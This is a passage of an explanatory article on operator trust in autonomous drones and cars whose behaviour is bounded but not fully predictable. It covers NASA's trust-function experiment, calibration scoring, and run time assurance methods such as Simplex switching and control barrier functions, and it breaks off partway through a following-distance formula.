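# Operator trust in autonomous vehicles and drones whose behaviour is bounded but not fully predictable

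## Why exact prediction fails and what operators need instead

Autonomous drones and automated cars make some of their own decisions about where to go and how to get there, but a person, the operator, usually remains responsible for the result. The operator has to judge when to step in. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) treat this judgement largely as a question of trust. It is fairly easy when the vehicle does the same thing every time, but harder when the vehicle reacts to events nobody planned for, because the operator cannot know in advance exactly what it will do.

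Suppose a storm cell forms across the route of a delivery drone on a ten-minute flight, and the drone's onboard planner steers around it by picking one of five headings every ten seconds. The flight then contains 60 choices and 5^60 possible paths, about 9 × 10^41. A simulator running a billion flights a second would need more than 10^25 years to simulate them all. This count leaves out wind, other traffic and sensor error, any of which can change the heading the planner picks.

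The number of possible paths overstates the difficulty of testing, because many are absurd zigzags and many others differ by only a few metres. A tester can fly a sample and infer the rest, but only where small changes in the weather produce small changes in the route. If a storm is 200 metres further east, the planner may send the aircraft south of it instead of north, over a different town. A test on one side of such a switch gives little information about the other, and nobody has a list of where these switches occur.

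### What "non-deterministic" means

Engineers use "non-deterministic" for several different situations. In the strict sense, it means that identical inputs can lead to different outputs. A planner that draws candidate routes at random and keeps the best one behaves this way, so a tester who repeats a test may get a different result.

An adaptive system learns from experience, so its response to the same inputs changes over time. If a drone updates its model of the wind after every flight, the results of a test in March may not hold for later flights.

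Some autonomous vehicles are unpredictable to their operators even though their software is fully deterministic. A planner given the same sensor log twice will return the same route, but no real flight repeats the log, and no operator can run the planner's calculation in their head. Such a vehicle is *effectively non-deterministic*, meaning it has too many possible behaviours to list or foresee, even if its code contains no randomness or learning.

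The distinction matters for safety rules. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) point out in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that two aviation safety standards, the military MIL-STD-882D and the civil SAE ARP 4761, imply that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input. The deterministic planner would meet that condition, but its operator would be no better able to predict which way the drone will go around the storm.

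### Trust as a barrier to civil aviation

*Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014) considers the problem for the whole of US airspace. It attributes the non-determinism of "adaptive/nondeterministic" systems to both environmental noise and complex internal architecture. The software guidance it cites, DO-178B, calls for extensive examination and testing of every logic path, but the expert committee judged that this could not scale to the most complex autonomous software. Simulation helps because a computer can run millions of scenarios in a short time, but a million simulated flights would cover only about one path in 10^36 for the drone above. The committee warned that even a statistical evaluation might not be adequate.

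The committee identified four barriers as particularly challenging: trust, certification, verification and validation, and decision making by adaptive and nondeterministic systems. (Verification checks that a product meets its specification; validation checks that it serves its intended purpose.) The committee listed trust separately because it held that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" to make people trust such a system. In its view, people come to trust a system through evidence and experience, and a certificate supplies only part of that.

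The National Research Council committee described building trust as estimating the bounds of a system's performance and of the control actions it will take, and contrasted this with exhaustive testing. It called for mechanisms that restrict what a system can do. Its list of eight research projects began with methods to "characterize and bound" the behaviour of these systems over their whole life. For airspace that old and new aircraft share, the committee also wanted enough transparency for people and machines to understand each other's intentions and plans.

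The combined proposal is that engineers verify a space of allowed behaviour instead of every decision, and that an interface shows the operator what the vehicle intends to do within that space.

The delivery drone's allowed space might be defined by an altitude band, a minimum distance from the storm, a ban on flying over the town and a battery reserve. Such limits are *behavioural bounds*. They are easier to verify than paths because an engineer can ignore the paths and show only that the drone starts in a permitted state, that every permitted state offers at least one action leading to another permitted state, and that the drone takes only such actions. All of the 10^41 paths then stay inside the limits. The proof has to cover disturbances such as gusts, and it is only as good as the model of them. Where the planner is too complex for a proof, engineers can add *run time assurance*, a separate,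 simpler mechanism that overrides the planner before it breaks a limit. The other half of the proposal is an *intent display*, which might draw the new route on a map as soon as the planner has computed it. Anna Trujillo of NASA later tested the combination with operators of a simulated drone.

Bounds exclude only the harms that someone specified. A drone can stay within every limit and still take a needless detour and deliver late, so the operator still has to judge its behaviour within those limits.

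The committee expected regulators to loosen the limits as confidence grew, and compared this with twin-engine airliners. As engines proved reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gradually let airlines fly these aircraft further from a diversion airport. The comparison is a reasonable case for loosening limits in small steps, but a weaker guide to measuring reliability. An engine failure is a well-defined event that an airline can count over many flight hours. Poor judgement by software is harder to define, and if the software keeps learning, last year's record comes from a somewhat different version of it.

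### Testing the operator's understanding

Lyons and colleagues argue that verification and validation should cover the operator's understanding of the vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. They start from a warning by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that growing code and nondeterministic algorithms will make exhaustive testing prohibitively expensive. They also observe that airworthiness certification relies heavily on the human pilot to deal with whatever testing missed. That reliance makes little sense if the pilot cannot tell when the system is getting into difficulty.

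They would verify trustworthiness through transparency. Designers, testers and users would each check the system's goals, awareness of its surroundings, handling of the task, reasoning and division of labour with people. A designer should be able to trace the system's logic back to the code, while a user should be able to follow the logic and see why errors might occur.

Validation would come through scenario-based training, in which the operator and vehicle work through exercises that get harder, with less help, as the operator improves. Some exercises would use degraded communication links or conflicting sensor data, and others would give the system tasks it does badly, so that trainees learn the system's limits. Lyons and colleagues would keep the existing software checks, but hope that the additions might make those checks less burdensome.

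One objection is that training scenarios are also a sample, and a much smaller one than a simulator can run. The defence would be that trainees learn a rule about when the system struggles and apply it to new cases. That is plausible, but the article is a proposal and contains no trial of the method. A trainee's confidence is also not evidence that the vehicle is safe, so a certifier would have to assess the two separately.

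### Operators and their trust

The term "operator" covers people who see the vehicle from very different positions. The National Research Council committee used it for pilots, air traffic controllers, airline operations staff and others who deal directly with the system. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority distinguishes the drone flyer, who flies the aircraft, from the drone operator, who is responsible for managing it. For *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six people across both roles, with between 6 and 400 logged flying hours, and found that past experience shaped their trust and expectations. On the road, a driver may supervise an automated car from behind the wheel, while a remote assistant helps a driverless one from an office when it gets stuck. A pilot aboard can feel the turbulence that explains a sudden turn, but someone supervising a drone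 through a screen, with few sensory cues and a delay on the link, may well mistake the same turn for a fault.

In the field's standard definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task or following its advice. Trust does not always determine reliance. An operator may trust the drone's planner but still steer by hand because switching the planner on takes too long, and an overloaded operator may accept a route they doubt.

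*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They use *resolution* to mean how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if an operator gives almost the same trust rating to a planner that is right 95% of the time and to one that is right 60% of the time.

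Bad calibration leads to two kinds of failure, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course and run aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms for much of it. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. If a storm conflict occurs on one flight in a thousand and the alarm goes off falsely on one in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven are false, and operators learn to ignore them.

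Trust also has sources other than the system's performance. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted it into three layers, which Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, apply to driving:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality.
- Situational trust belongs to a particular moment, and depends on things like the weather, the manoeuvre and the person's self-confidence.
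- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Its initial part forms before first use, from manuals, media and other people, and its dynamic part forms during use.

Walker and colleagues consider situational and learned trust hard to separate, since drivers learn something from every situation they experience. They prefer to distinguish expectations before use from calibration during use. With either distinction, an experimenter who collects a trust rating after one calm flight is measuring a mix of the person's temperament, the easy conditions and whatever the person has learned about the drone.

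What an interface reveals can change the learned part. *Transparency* is the extent to which an interface reveals a system's goals, reasons and expected outcomes. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divided it into levels in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. In their SAT model, as Chen, Barnes and colleagues later summarised it, level 1 covers the system's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its projected outcomes and their uncertainty. For the drone, level 1 would be the new route south of the storm. Level 2 would add that the northern route breaks the minimum distance, and level 3 that the drone should arrive six minutes late, give or take two. Several experiments have since compared displays with different levels. Lyons and colleagues object that the model leaves out what a particular user already knows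 and when the information arrives.

### Scoring reliance

To find out whether a display has improved calibration, an experimenter must compare the operator's choices with the quality of the advice. Suppose a planner recommends 100 routes, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The operator accepts 76 of the right ones and refuses 8 of the wrong ones. The *hit rate*, the share of right advice that the operator accepts, is 76/80, or 95%. The *correct rejection rate*, the share of wrong advice that the operator refuses, is 8/20, or 40%.

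The hit rate and the correct rejection rate are both necessary because either one is trivial to maximise alone. An operator who accepts every route has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, and makes 80 correct decisions out of 100. The operator in the example makes 84, because checking led them to reject 8 bad routes but also 4 good ones.

Now imagine two redesigns of the display, with invented results:

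| | Original | Redesign A | Redesign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 | 76 |
| Wrong advice refused (of 20) | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 82 | 92 |

Redesign A raises operators' trust in the planner but makes their decisions slightly worse. If accepting a bad route is weighted ten times as heavily as refusing a good one, the error total rises from 124 to 171. With Redesign B, the total falls from 124 to 44 but the trust rating stays the same, so researchers who compared only trust ratings would have chosen A.

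The scores can be calculated only if someone knows which advice was right, which is simple in a simulator but often impossible in the field, where nobody flies the refused route. The correct rejection rate is also imprecise, because a good planner is seldom wrong and there are few cases to count. If operators refuse 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%.

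Trust in a machine can change while its behaviour stays the same. Lyons and colleagues describe a virtual evacuation experiment in which a guide robot lost people's trust by making navigation errors. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake had no effect, but the same words given just before people decided whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely, though it navigated no better than before. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 30 studies for its experimental comparisons, in which human factors shifted trust by about half a standard deviation (0.49), nearly as much as automation factors (0.53). In the correlational studies, human factors had a much weaker association with trust than automation factors did (0.16 against 0.41).

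Ordinary use can also raise trust without teaching operators the system's limits. Walker and colleagues recount a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. The drivers read the manual and drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that the manual had described but the drivers never encountered on the road tended to disappear from their mental model of the system. The same rise in trust could have been an improvement for a driver who began by distrusting a reliable system, so trust ratings have to be compared with what the system can do.

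## A NASA experiment with a bounded but unpredictable drone

*Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival* describes a small experiment that Anna Trujillo ran at NASA's Langley Research Center with internal research funding from 2016. The experiment combined limits on the drone's behaviour, a display of its intent and a measure of trust. People watched a simulated drone fly towards a gate, a point in space that it had to reach at a set time, and rated their confidence that it would get there. Trujillo used the ratings to fit a "trust function", a formula for predicting an operator's confidence.

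The long-term aim was to let one person supervise several vehicles with different missions. Trujillo was concerned about disuse and misuse of the vehicles. If software could predict the operator's trust during a mission, it could change the information on the display before trust became too low or too high.

### A circuit in place of a planner

Trujillo needed a drone whose movements stayed within a known range but were unpredictable in detail. She used the output of a simulated Chua's circuit as the drone's deviations from its planned latitude, longitude, altitude and time. Chua's circuit is a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current are chaotic, meaning that they keep oscillating without settling into a repeating pattern. It has only three variables and she needed four, so she ran it twice for each scenario with different resistances.

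Chua's circuit is deterministic. Galias and Tucker, in *On the Existence of the Double Scroll Attractor for the Chua's Circuit*, describe it with three equations for the rates at which two voltages (x₁ and x₂) and a current (x₃) change:

C₁ · dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁)/R − g(x₁)

C₂ · dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂)/R + x₃

L · dx₃/dt = −x₂ − R₀ · x₃

Here C₁ and C₂ are capacitances, L is an inductance, R and R₀ are resistances, and g(x₁) is the current through a nonlinear resistor. None of the terms is random, so the same starting values always produce the same curve. Prediction fails because small differences in the starting values grow. With the component values that Galias and Tucker chose, a tiny difference near the circuit's central balance point can double about every 3.4 units of the model's time. Two curves that pass close to this point almost together can leave on opposite sides. Similarly, a small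 shift in the weather can determine whether the delivery drone goes north or south of a storm.

Galias and Tucker nevertheless proved a limit on where the circuit can go. Every curve that starts in a region they defined either returns to it or comes to rest at the balance point. A computer covered the region with small boxes and calculated, with guaranteed error margins, where the points in each box would end up. A standard method handled 5,101 of the 5,133 boxes along one part of the region's border, and the other 32 needed a special method because their curves passed too close to the balance point. The proof rules out an escape without predicting any curve for long. Behavioural bounds on a drone are supposed to work the same way.

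The proof holds for one set of component values. Trujillo changed the values between scenarios and relied on general theory to claim that the output stays within a range. This hardly matters in a 30-second simulation, because the experimenter can look up the largest deviation afterwards. On a real aircraft, a proof for slightly different settings would not be good enough.

The circuit's deviations have no cause, which is a bigger weakness in a substitute for a planner. A planner leaves the route because of a storm or another aircraft, and an operator who can see the storm can judge whether the detour makes sense. Trujillo's drone simply wandered, so watching it was more like supervising an aircraft with poor navigation than one that makes decisions.

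### The drone's limits and the gate's tolerance

Trujillo limited how far the simulated drone could stray from its path, and separately defined how close it had to get to the gate to count as reaching it. Positions are in normalised units.

| | Latitude and altitude | Longitude | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's limit, low deviation | ±10 | ±10 | ±5 s |
| Drone's limit, medium deviation | ±12 | ±12 | ±7 s |
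| Drone's limit, high deviation | ±14 | ±14 | ±9 s |
| Drone's limit, "Exceed" scenario | ±14 | ±16 | ±7 s |
| Acceptable at the gate | ±10 | ±10 | ±5 s |

With low deviation, the drone could not miss the gate, because its largest possible error equalled the gate's tolerance. With medium or high deviation, it could stay within its limits and still miss. Trujillo describes only the Exceed scenario as actually out of bounds at the end of the run. This suggests that the drone reached the gate in all the others, though she does not list the scenarios in which it did.

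The displays marked the gate's tolerance, but Trujillo describes no display of the drone's own limits. An operator who knew that the drone could never stray more than 10 units could have answered "100" at the first question. The experiment therefore did not test whether people trust a vehicle more when they know its proven limits, although one of the project's stated aims was to tell the operator the range of possible behaviour.

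### What the operators saw and did

The drone flew four kinds of path: a straight, level line; a straight climb or descent; a sweep back and forth, like a plough across a field, while changing height; and a rising or falling helix.

There were five displays, each of which added something to the one before:

1. A trajectory view showed the drone's current position and its prescribed path.
2. A second panel predicted how far off the drone would be at the gate. It had one dot each for latitude, longitude, altitude and time, green if the prediction was within tolerance and red if not.
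3. Bars around the dots showed the range of possible values, which could extend further on one side than on the other.
4. Numbers gave the predicted deviation and the two ends of its range.
5. Percentages gave the likelihood of those values.

In SAT model terms, the panel showed projected outcomes and eventually their uncertainty (level 3), but no reasons (level 2). Trujillo suggests that adding the reasoning behind the prediction might affect trust. There would have been little reasoning to add for the circuit, since its wandering had no reasons behind it.

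The predictions were also fairly crude, because they were based on the drone's average velocity over the previous five seconds. That may be a poor guide to where a drone that deviates chaotically will be 20 seconds later. Trujillo does not report how often the panel was right, and an operator who doubted it early in a run may have had good reason to.

Each subject completed 15 runs of 30 seconds, three with each display, and had two practice runs whenever the display changed. The simulation paused at 10 seconds, at 20 seconds and at the end, and each time subjects answered the question "How confident are you that the drone would reach its gate?" on a scale from 0 to 100. After every run they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire that includes ratings of frustration and of one's own performance.

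Trujillo's error table lists nine subjects. With 15 runs each, they gave 135 final ratings if every run counted. Each subject watched seven and a half minutes of flight, not counting practice, and saw at most 15 of the 80 possible combinations of five displays, four kinds of path and four levels of deviation.

### The trust function

Trujillo fitted a linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted contributions from several factors. Her formula for the rating at the end of a run is:

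Final confidence = 36 + 0.24 × (rating at 20 s) + 0.21 × (rating at 10 s) + subject group + deviation + run order

- The subject group adds 15 points for people with low frustration and good performance, 9 for those in the middle, and nothing for those with high frustration and poor performance.
- Deviation adds 9 points unless it is high.
- Run order adds 6 points for runs early or late in the session, and nothing for those in the middle.

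An operator from the low-frustration group might rate the drone at 60 after 10 seconds and 70 after 20 seconds, in a middle run with lower deviation. These ratings contribute 12.6 and 16.8 points, so the prediction is 36 + 12.6 + 16.8 + 15 + 9 = 89.4. With high deviation and everything else unchanged, the prediction drops to 80.4.

The prediction depends heavily on the operator. It is 15 points higher for the low-frustration group than for the high-frustration group, which is the same increase as raising both earlier ratings by 33 points. Trujillo also concludes that newer information has the most influence, because the rating at 20 seconds is weighted more than the one at 10. The data hardly support this, since the weights differ by only 0.03 and she gives no margins of error for them. Her explanation for the run-order effect, that attention may lag in the middle of a mission, is equally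 tentative.

The software reported an accuracy of 62%, meaning that the formula accounts for 62% of the variation in final ratings, not that 62% of its predictions were correct. Its typical error is a little under 40% smaller than that from guessing the average rating every time. The mean error was between 5.5 and 10.4 points for eight of the nine subjects. For the ninth it was 24.6, with one prediction off by 43.1. Trujillo considers the formula fairly accurate, but these errors are for the same runs she used to fit it, and they would probably be larger for new operators.

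The formula also fails at both ends of the scale. Its highest possible prediction is 111, though the scale stops at 100. Its lowest is 36, for an operator who has answered "0" twice and is watching the drone head for a miss, and whose confidence should be close to zero.

It is also unclear how the formula treats the Exceed scenario. Trujillo defines high deviation as at least ±14 units in position and ±9 seconds in time, but the Exceed scenario reached only ±7 seconds. Read literally, the formula would add 9 points of confidence for the one drone she describes as ending out of bounds. She may well have grouped it with the hard scenarios, but she does not say so.

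### How objective the measure is

Trujillo wanted an objective measure of trust, unlike the questionnaires used in earlier research, but two of the formula's inputs are the operator's earlier answers to the same question. People who are confident at 20 seconds tend to be confident at 30, so these ratings would help predict the final one even if Trujillo had learned nothing from the experiment about what causes trust. The formula is also less useful if a system has to stop and ask the operator twice, because the system could use the latest answer instead.

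The subject groups have a similar problem. Trujillo calls this factor "personality", but she describes no personality test, and the frustration and performance scores probably come from the workload questionnaire, which subjects completed after giving their final rating. The groups also came from the same nine people whose ratings the formula then predicts. If the software grouped subjects who gave similar final ratings, the factor largely reflects which people gave higher ratings. It would not help with a new operator until that person had flown enough runs to be assigned to a group. Trujillo acknowledges that she would need more subjects to avoid tuning the formula to each individual.

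The software also scored each factor's importance to the prediction. The deviation level and run order, the only factors independent of what the operator reports, together scored 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the earlier ratings and 0.30 for the subject group.

### Why the display seemed to make no difference

The type of display did not significantly predict final confidence, and the formula has no term for it. This is awkward for the plan to have software manage trust by changing the display. Trujillo explains that the displays drew attention to deviations, so the deviation factor may already account for their effect.

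There are other possible explanations. If a display raised confidence in the first 20 seconds, the earlier ratings would already include much of its effect, leaving little further increase to measure at the end. The experiment was also small, with only 27 final ratings for each display. Trujillo does not say whether subjects saw the displays in different orders. If they all saw them in the same order, the display changed along with run order, and the six points for run order could partly be a display effect.

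Average confidence is the wrong test of a display. Suppose that half the drones in an experiment reach the gate and half miss. With a plain map, operators rate their confidence in both kinds at 70. With a better display, they give 90 to the drones that will arrive and 50 to those that will miss. The average is still 70, so a regression on display type alone would find no effect, even though operators can now tell the drones apart much better. To detect this improvement, Trujillo would have had to test whether the effect of the display depended on what the drone was about to do.

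### Confidence and actual arrival

Trujillo did not compare the confidence ratings with whether the drone reached its gate, although the simulator had that information. A simple check would have been whether roughly 80% of the runs that operators rated at about 80 ended successfully.

Without this comparison, the nine-point drop in confidence for high deviation could be a good or a bad sign. If the drone reached the gate in the high-deviation runs, as Trujillo's description of the Exceed scenario suggests, operators lost confidence in a drone that was going to succeed. If it often missed, their confidence should have fallen by far more than nine points.

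The question also measures confidence in the outcome, which is different from trust in the machine. An operator might answer "5" because they see a red dot and fully trust the display's prediction, or because the drone looks erratic and they trust neither the display nor the drone. The subjects had nothing at stake and only watched and rated, so the experiment has no measure of reliance, such as how often people would have taken over, and no hit rate or correct rejection rate.

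The experiment provides a workable design for a larger study and weak evidence that people lose confidence in a drone that strays far from its path. Trujillo calls the results preliminary and asks for longer runs and more subjects.

### What NASA did next

No larger version of the experiment seems to have followed. Trujillo, Gregory and Ackerman mention the trust function in *Evolving Relationship between Humans and Machines* only as preliminary research on measuring trust objectively, and add no new data. They also argue that automation should warn the operator in good time as it approaches the limits of its authority, which would require displaying the vehicle's own limits as well as the gate's.

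Allen, Alexandrov and Puig-Navarro, in *ATTRACTOR*, describe a much larger NASA project on the same general question, which ran from October 2017 to 2020 with researchers from four NASA centres and four universities. It aimed to lay the groundwork for certifying teams of autonomous aircraft, using search and rescue as its test case. The project grew out of Langley's Autonomy Incubator, where Trujillo had worked on earlier flights, and a different internal project on time-critical decisions. Allen and colleagues cite two of her papers with the Incubator but not the trust function, so ATTRACTOR was related to her experiment but did not continue it.

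ATTRACTOR's researchers distinguished trustworthiness from trust. They called a system trustworthy if it does what its designers intend and nothing else. They defined trust as a user's willingness to accept advice or direction from another member of the team and act on it. Trujillo's subjects received predictions but had nothing to act on, so her experiment could not have measured trust in this sense.

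NASA's project slides, *Autonomy Teaming & TRAjectories for Complex Trusted Operational Reliability* (2019), give an example of the kind of explanation that Trujillo's displays lacked. In a sample conversation, a drone reports that it must change its route because it has detected children in the area. The operator asks whether it is sure and receives an image, then asks about other routes and learns that they carry more risk for little benefit. The conversation is an illustration, not an experimental result. The slides leave open who has final authority, and describe presenting risk and uncertainty to people as "a big problem".

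The project's fact sheet, NASA's *ATTRACTOR* (2021), reports that the combined system worked reliably and safely in demonstrations that mixed real flight with simulation. The COVID pandemic indefinitely delayed the final flight test, in which drones and a ground rover were to search a wood and a building for a missing child. One of the project's two main questions was whether users would have justified trust in the system. Allen and colleagues judged the system feasible, but their overview includes no measurements of operators' trust. Research on trust continued at Langley, where Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie (2021), in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, set out approaches for new kinds of air transport.

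ATTRACTOR also exposed a difficulty that Trujillo avoided by using a Chua's circuit. The circuit's equations are short and fully known, so a mathematician can prove the limits of its behaviour. A search drone may depend on software that has learned to recognise objects in images, and Allen and colleagues warn that the safe operating range of such software may be hard or even impossible to define. Changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make the software badly misclassify an image, and there may be no way to know beforehand which changes will do so. Allen and colleagues expect engineers to need a variety of monitoring and backup techniques.

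## How limits on a vehicle's behaviour are set and enforced

Run time assurance lets engineers use complex software, such as a learned planner, without proving that it is safe. They put a simpler mechanism between the software and the motors, and prove that this mechanism keeps the vehicle within its limits whatever the software commands.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the mechanism as a filter that receives the main controller's command and passes on either that command or a safe replacement. The safety proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can be a route planner, a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers can update a planner without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller, and a delivery planner that kept running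 into its limits would complete few deliveries.

### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has four parts besides the vehicle:

- The primary controller flies the mission. It is too complex for engineers to verify fully.
- The backup controller has a simple job, such as braking to a hover.
- The monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a limit.
- The decision logic sends either the primary or the backup command to the motors.

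Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no limit, but it cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits indefinitely. The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in the safe set.

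Take the delivery drone again, and put a *geofence*, a virtual boundary that it must not cross, around the town. The drone is flying straight at the fence at 10 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres to stop. A Simplex system might run through these steps ten times a second:

1. Read the planner's command, which here is to carry on at 10 m/s.
2. Predict where the drone will be after one more step, which is 1 metre closer to the fence.
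3. Predict the path from there if the backup controller brakes fully.
4. If that path ends in a hover short of the fence, send the planner's command. If it does not, send the backup command now.

When the drone is 18 metres from the fence, its next step would leave 17 metres, which is enough to stop, so the planner keeps control. At 17 metres, the next step would leave only 16, which is too little, so the backup controller brakes at once and the drone stops about 30 centimetres short of the fence. A real system would add a buffer.

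The backup path has to end somewhere the vehicle can stay. A multirotor drone can hover and a car can stop, but an aeroplane needs something like a holding circle.

Engineers can also compute the whole safe set before the flight, so the monitor only has to check whether the drone is inside it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this reduces onboard computing but becomes intractable for complicated vehicles, and usually produces a smaller safe set than necessary. Predicting the backup path in flight works better when the surroundings change, though the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

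In-flight prediction also allows the use of an unverified backup controller. If that controller fails to find a safe path at some step, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check. The guarantee therefore depends on the checker and its model of the vehicle.

Designers must also choose when the primary controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the drone is out of danger, the primary controller may steer it towards the fence again and the backup controller may brake again, several times a second. This rapid switching, known as chatter, wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem. Setting different thresholds for stopping and releasing the vehicle also helps. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms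 in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground rover in a coastal defence scenario. In some of their runs, a safety board stopped a drone that came within 10 metres of an obstacle and released it only when it was more than 12 metres away.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex system passes on the planner's commands until the last moment and then brakes hard. The main alternative is a filter that intervenes gradually. At each instant, it selects the command closest to the planner's that satisfies a safety condition. If the planner's own command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

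The condition uses a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x, such as its position and speed. The function measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside, so the safe set consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. If some available command always satisfies the condition, h is a *control barrier function*. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this linear form, but any continuous function that increases with h and is zero at h = 0 can replace γh.

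For a geofence in one dimension, the simplest choice for h is the distance d to the fence. If a drone approaches the fence at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With γ = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at no more than 10 m/s when 20 metres away and 2 m/s when 4 metres away. A drone that flies exactly at this cap halves its distance to the fence every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it.

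This calculation assumes that the drone can change its speed as quickly as the rule requires. At 40 metres the cap is 20 m/s, but a drone that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop from that speed, so it could obey the cap and still fly over the town. The table compares the cap with the highest speed from which the drone can stop within d metres, √(2 × 3 × d).

| Distance to fence | Cap from v ≤ 0.5d | Highest speed that allows a stop |
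|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| 24 m | 12 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 100 m | 50 m/s | 24.5 m/s |

Within 24 metres of the fence, the simple cap is stricter than it needs to be. Further out, it lets the drone fly too fast to stop in time.

There is a mathematical problem as well. The planner and the filter control the drone's acceleration, but the rate at which the distance shrinks depends only on its present speed. No acceleration command can change that instantly, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues solve both problems, in an example with a maximum braking rate of 1, by including the braking limit in h. For a drone that can brake at a rate a, the equivalent function is

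h = 2ad − v²

which reaches zero exactly when the stopping distance equals the distance left. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ γ(2ad − v²)/(2v) − a

With a = 3 m/s², γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the rule permits the drone to accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s² when it is 60 metres from the fence, but only 0.5 m/s² at 40 metres. At 20 metres the drone must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at the edge of the safe set it must brake at the full 3 m/s².

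By the same formula, the filter starts to slow a drone cruising at 10 m/s when it is about 37 metres away, whereas the Simplex system doesn't intervene until about 17 metres. The filter makes the smallest possible change at each instant, but it interferes for longer. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated both designs on a similar problem, where the filters intervened more smoothly and were slightly more conservative.

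A larger γ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents an industrial filter in which engineers use a single parameter to set how early and how abruptly it intervenes. According to the paper, filters based on a precomputed safe set typically act only at that set's edge.

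Wind weakens all of these guarantees unless the rule allows for it. A gust that pushes the drone towards the fence at 0.5 m/s² reduces its effective braking to 2.5 m/s². A drone flying at 15.5 m/s, 40 metres from the fence, would then need 48 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues add a bounded disturbance to the model and require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within those bounds. Wabersich and colleagues also assume bounded disturbances. Their guarantee applies to their exact calculation, but not in the same way to the faster, learned approximation they offer for systems with little computing time.

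### Following distance on the road

An automated car has to keep clear of vehicles that other people are driving, so its limits cannot all be fixed in place like a geofence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such limits, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

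"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Its target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. The paper estimates that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the driving whenever they changed the planning software.

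Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash, provided that other road users behave within reasonable assumptions. They do not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because when it is surrounded by others on a motorway, no manoeuvre can guarantee that none of them will hit it.

The rule for following another car comes from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The automated car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates during that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe gap is the distance that the rear car covers minus the distance that the front car covers:

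gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_front)

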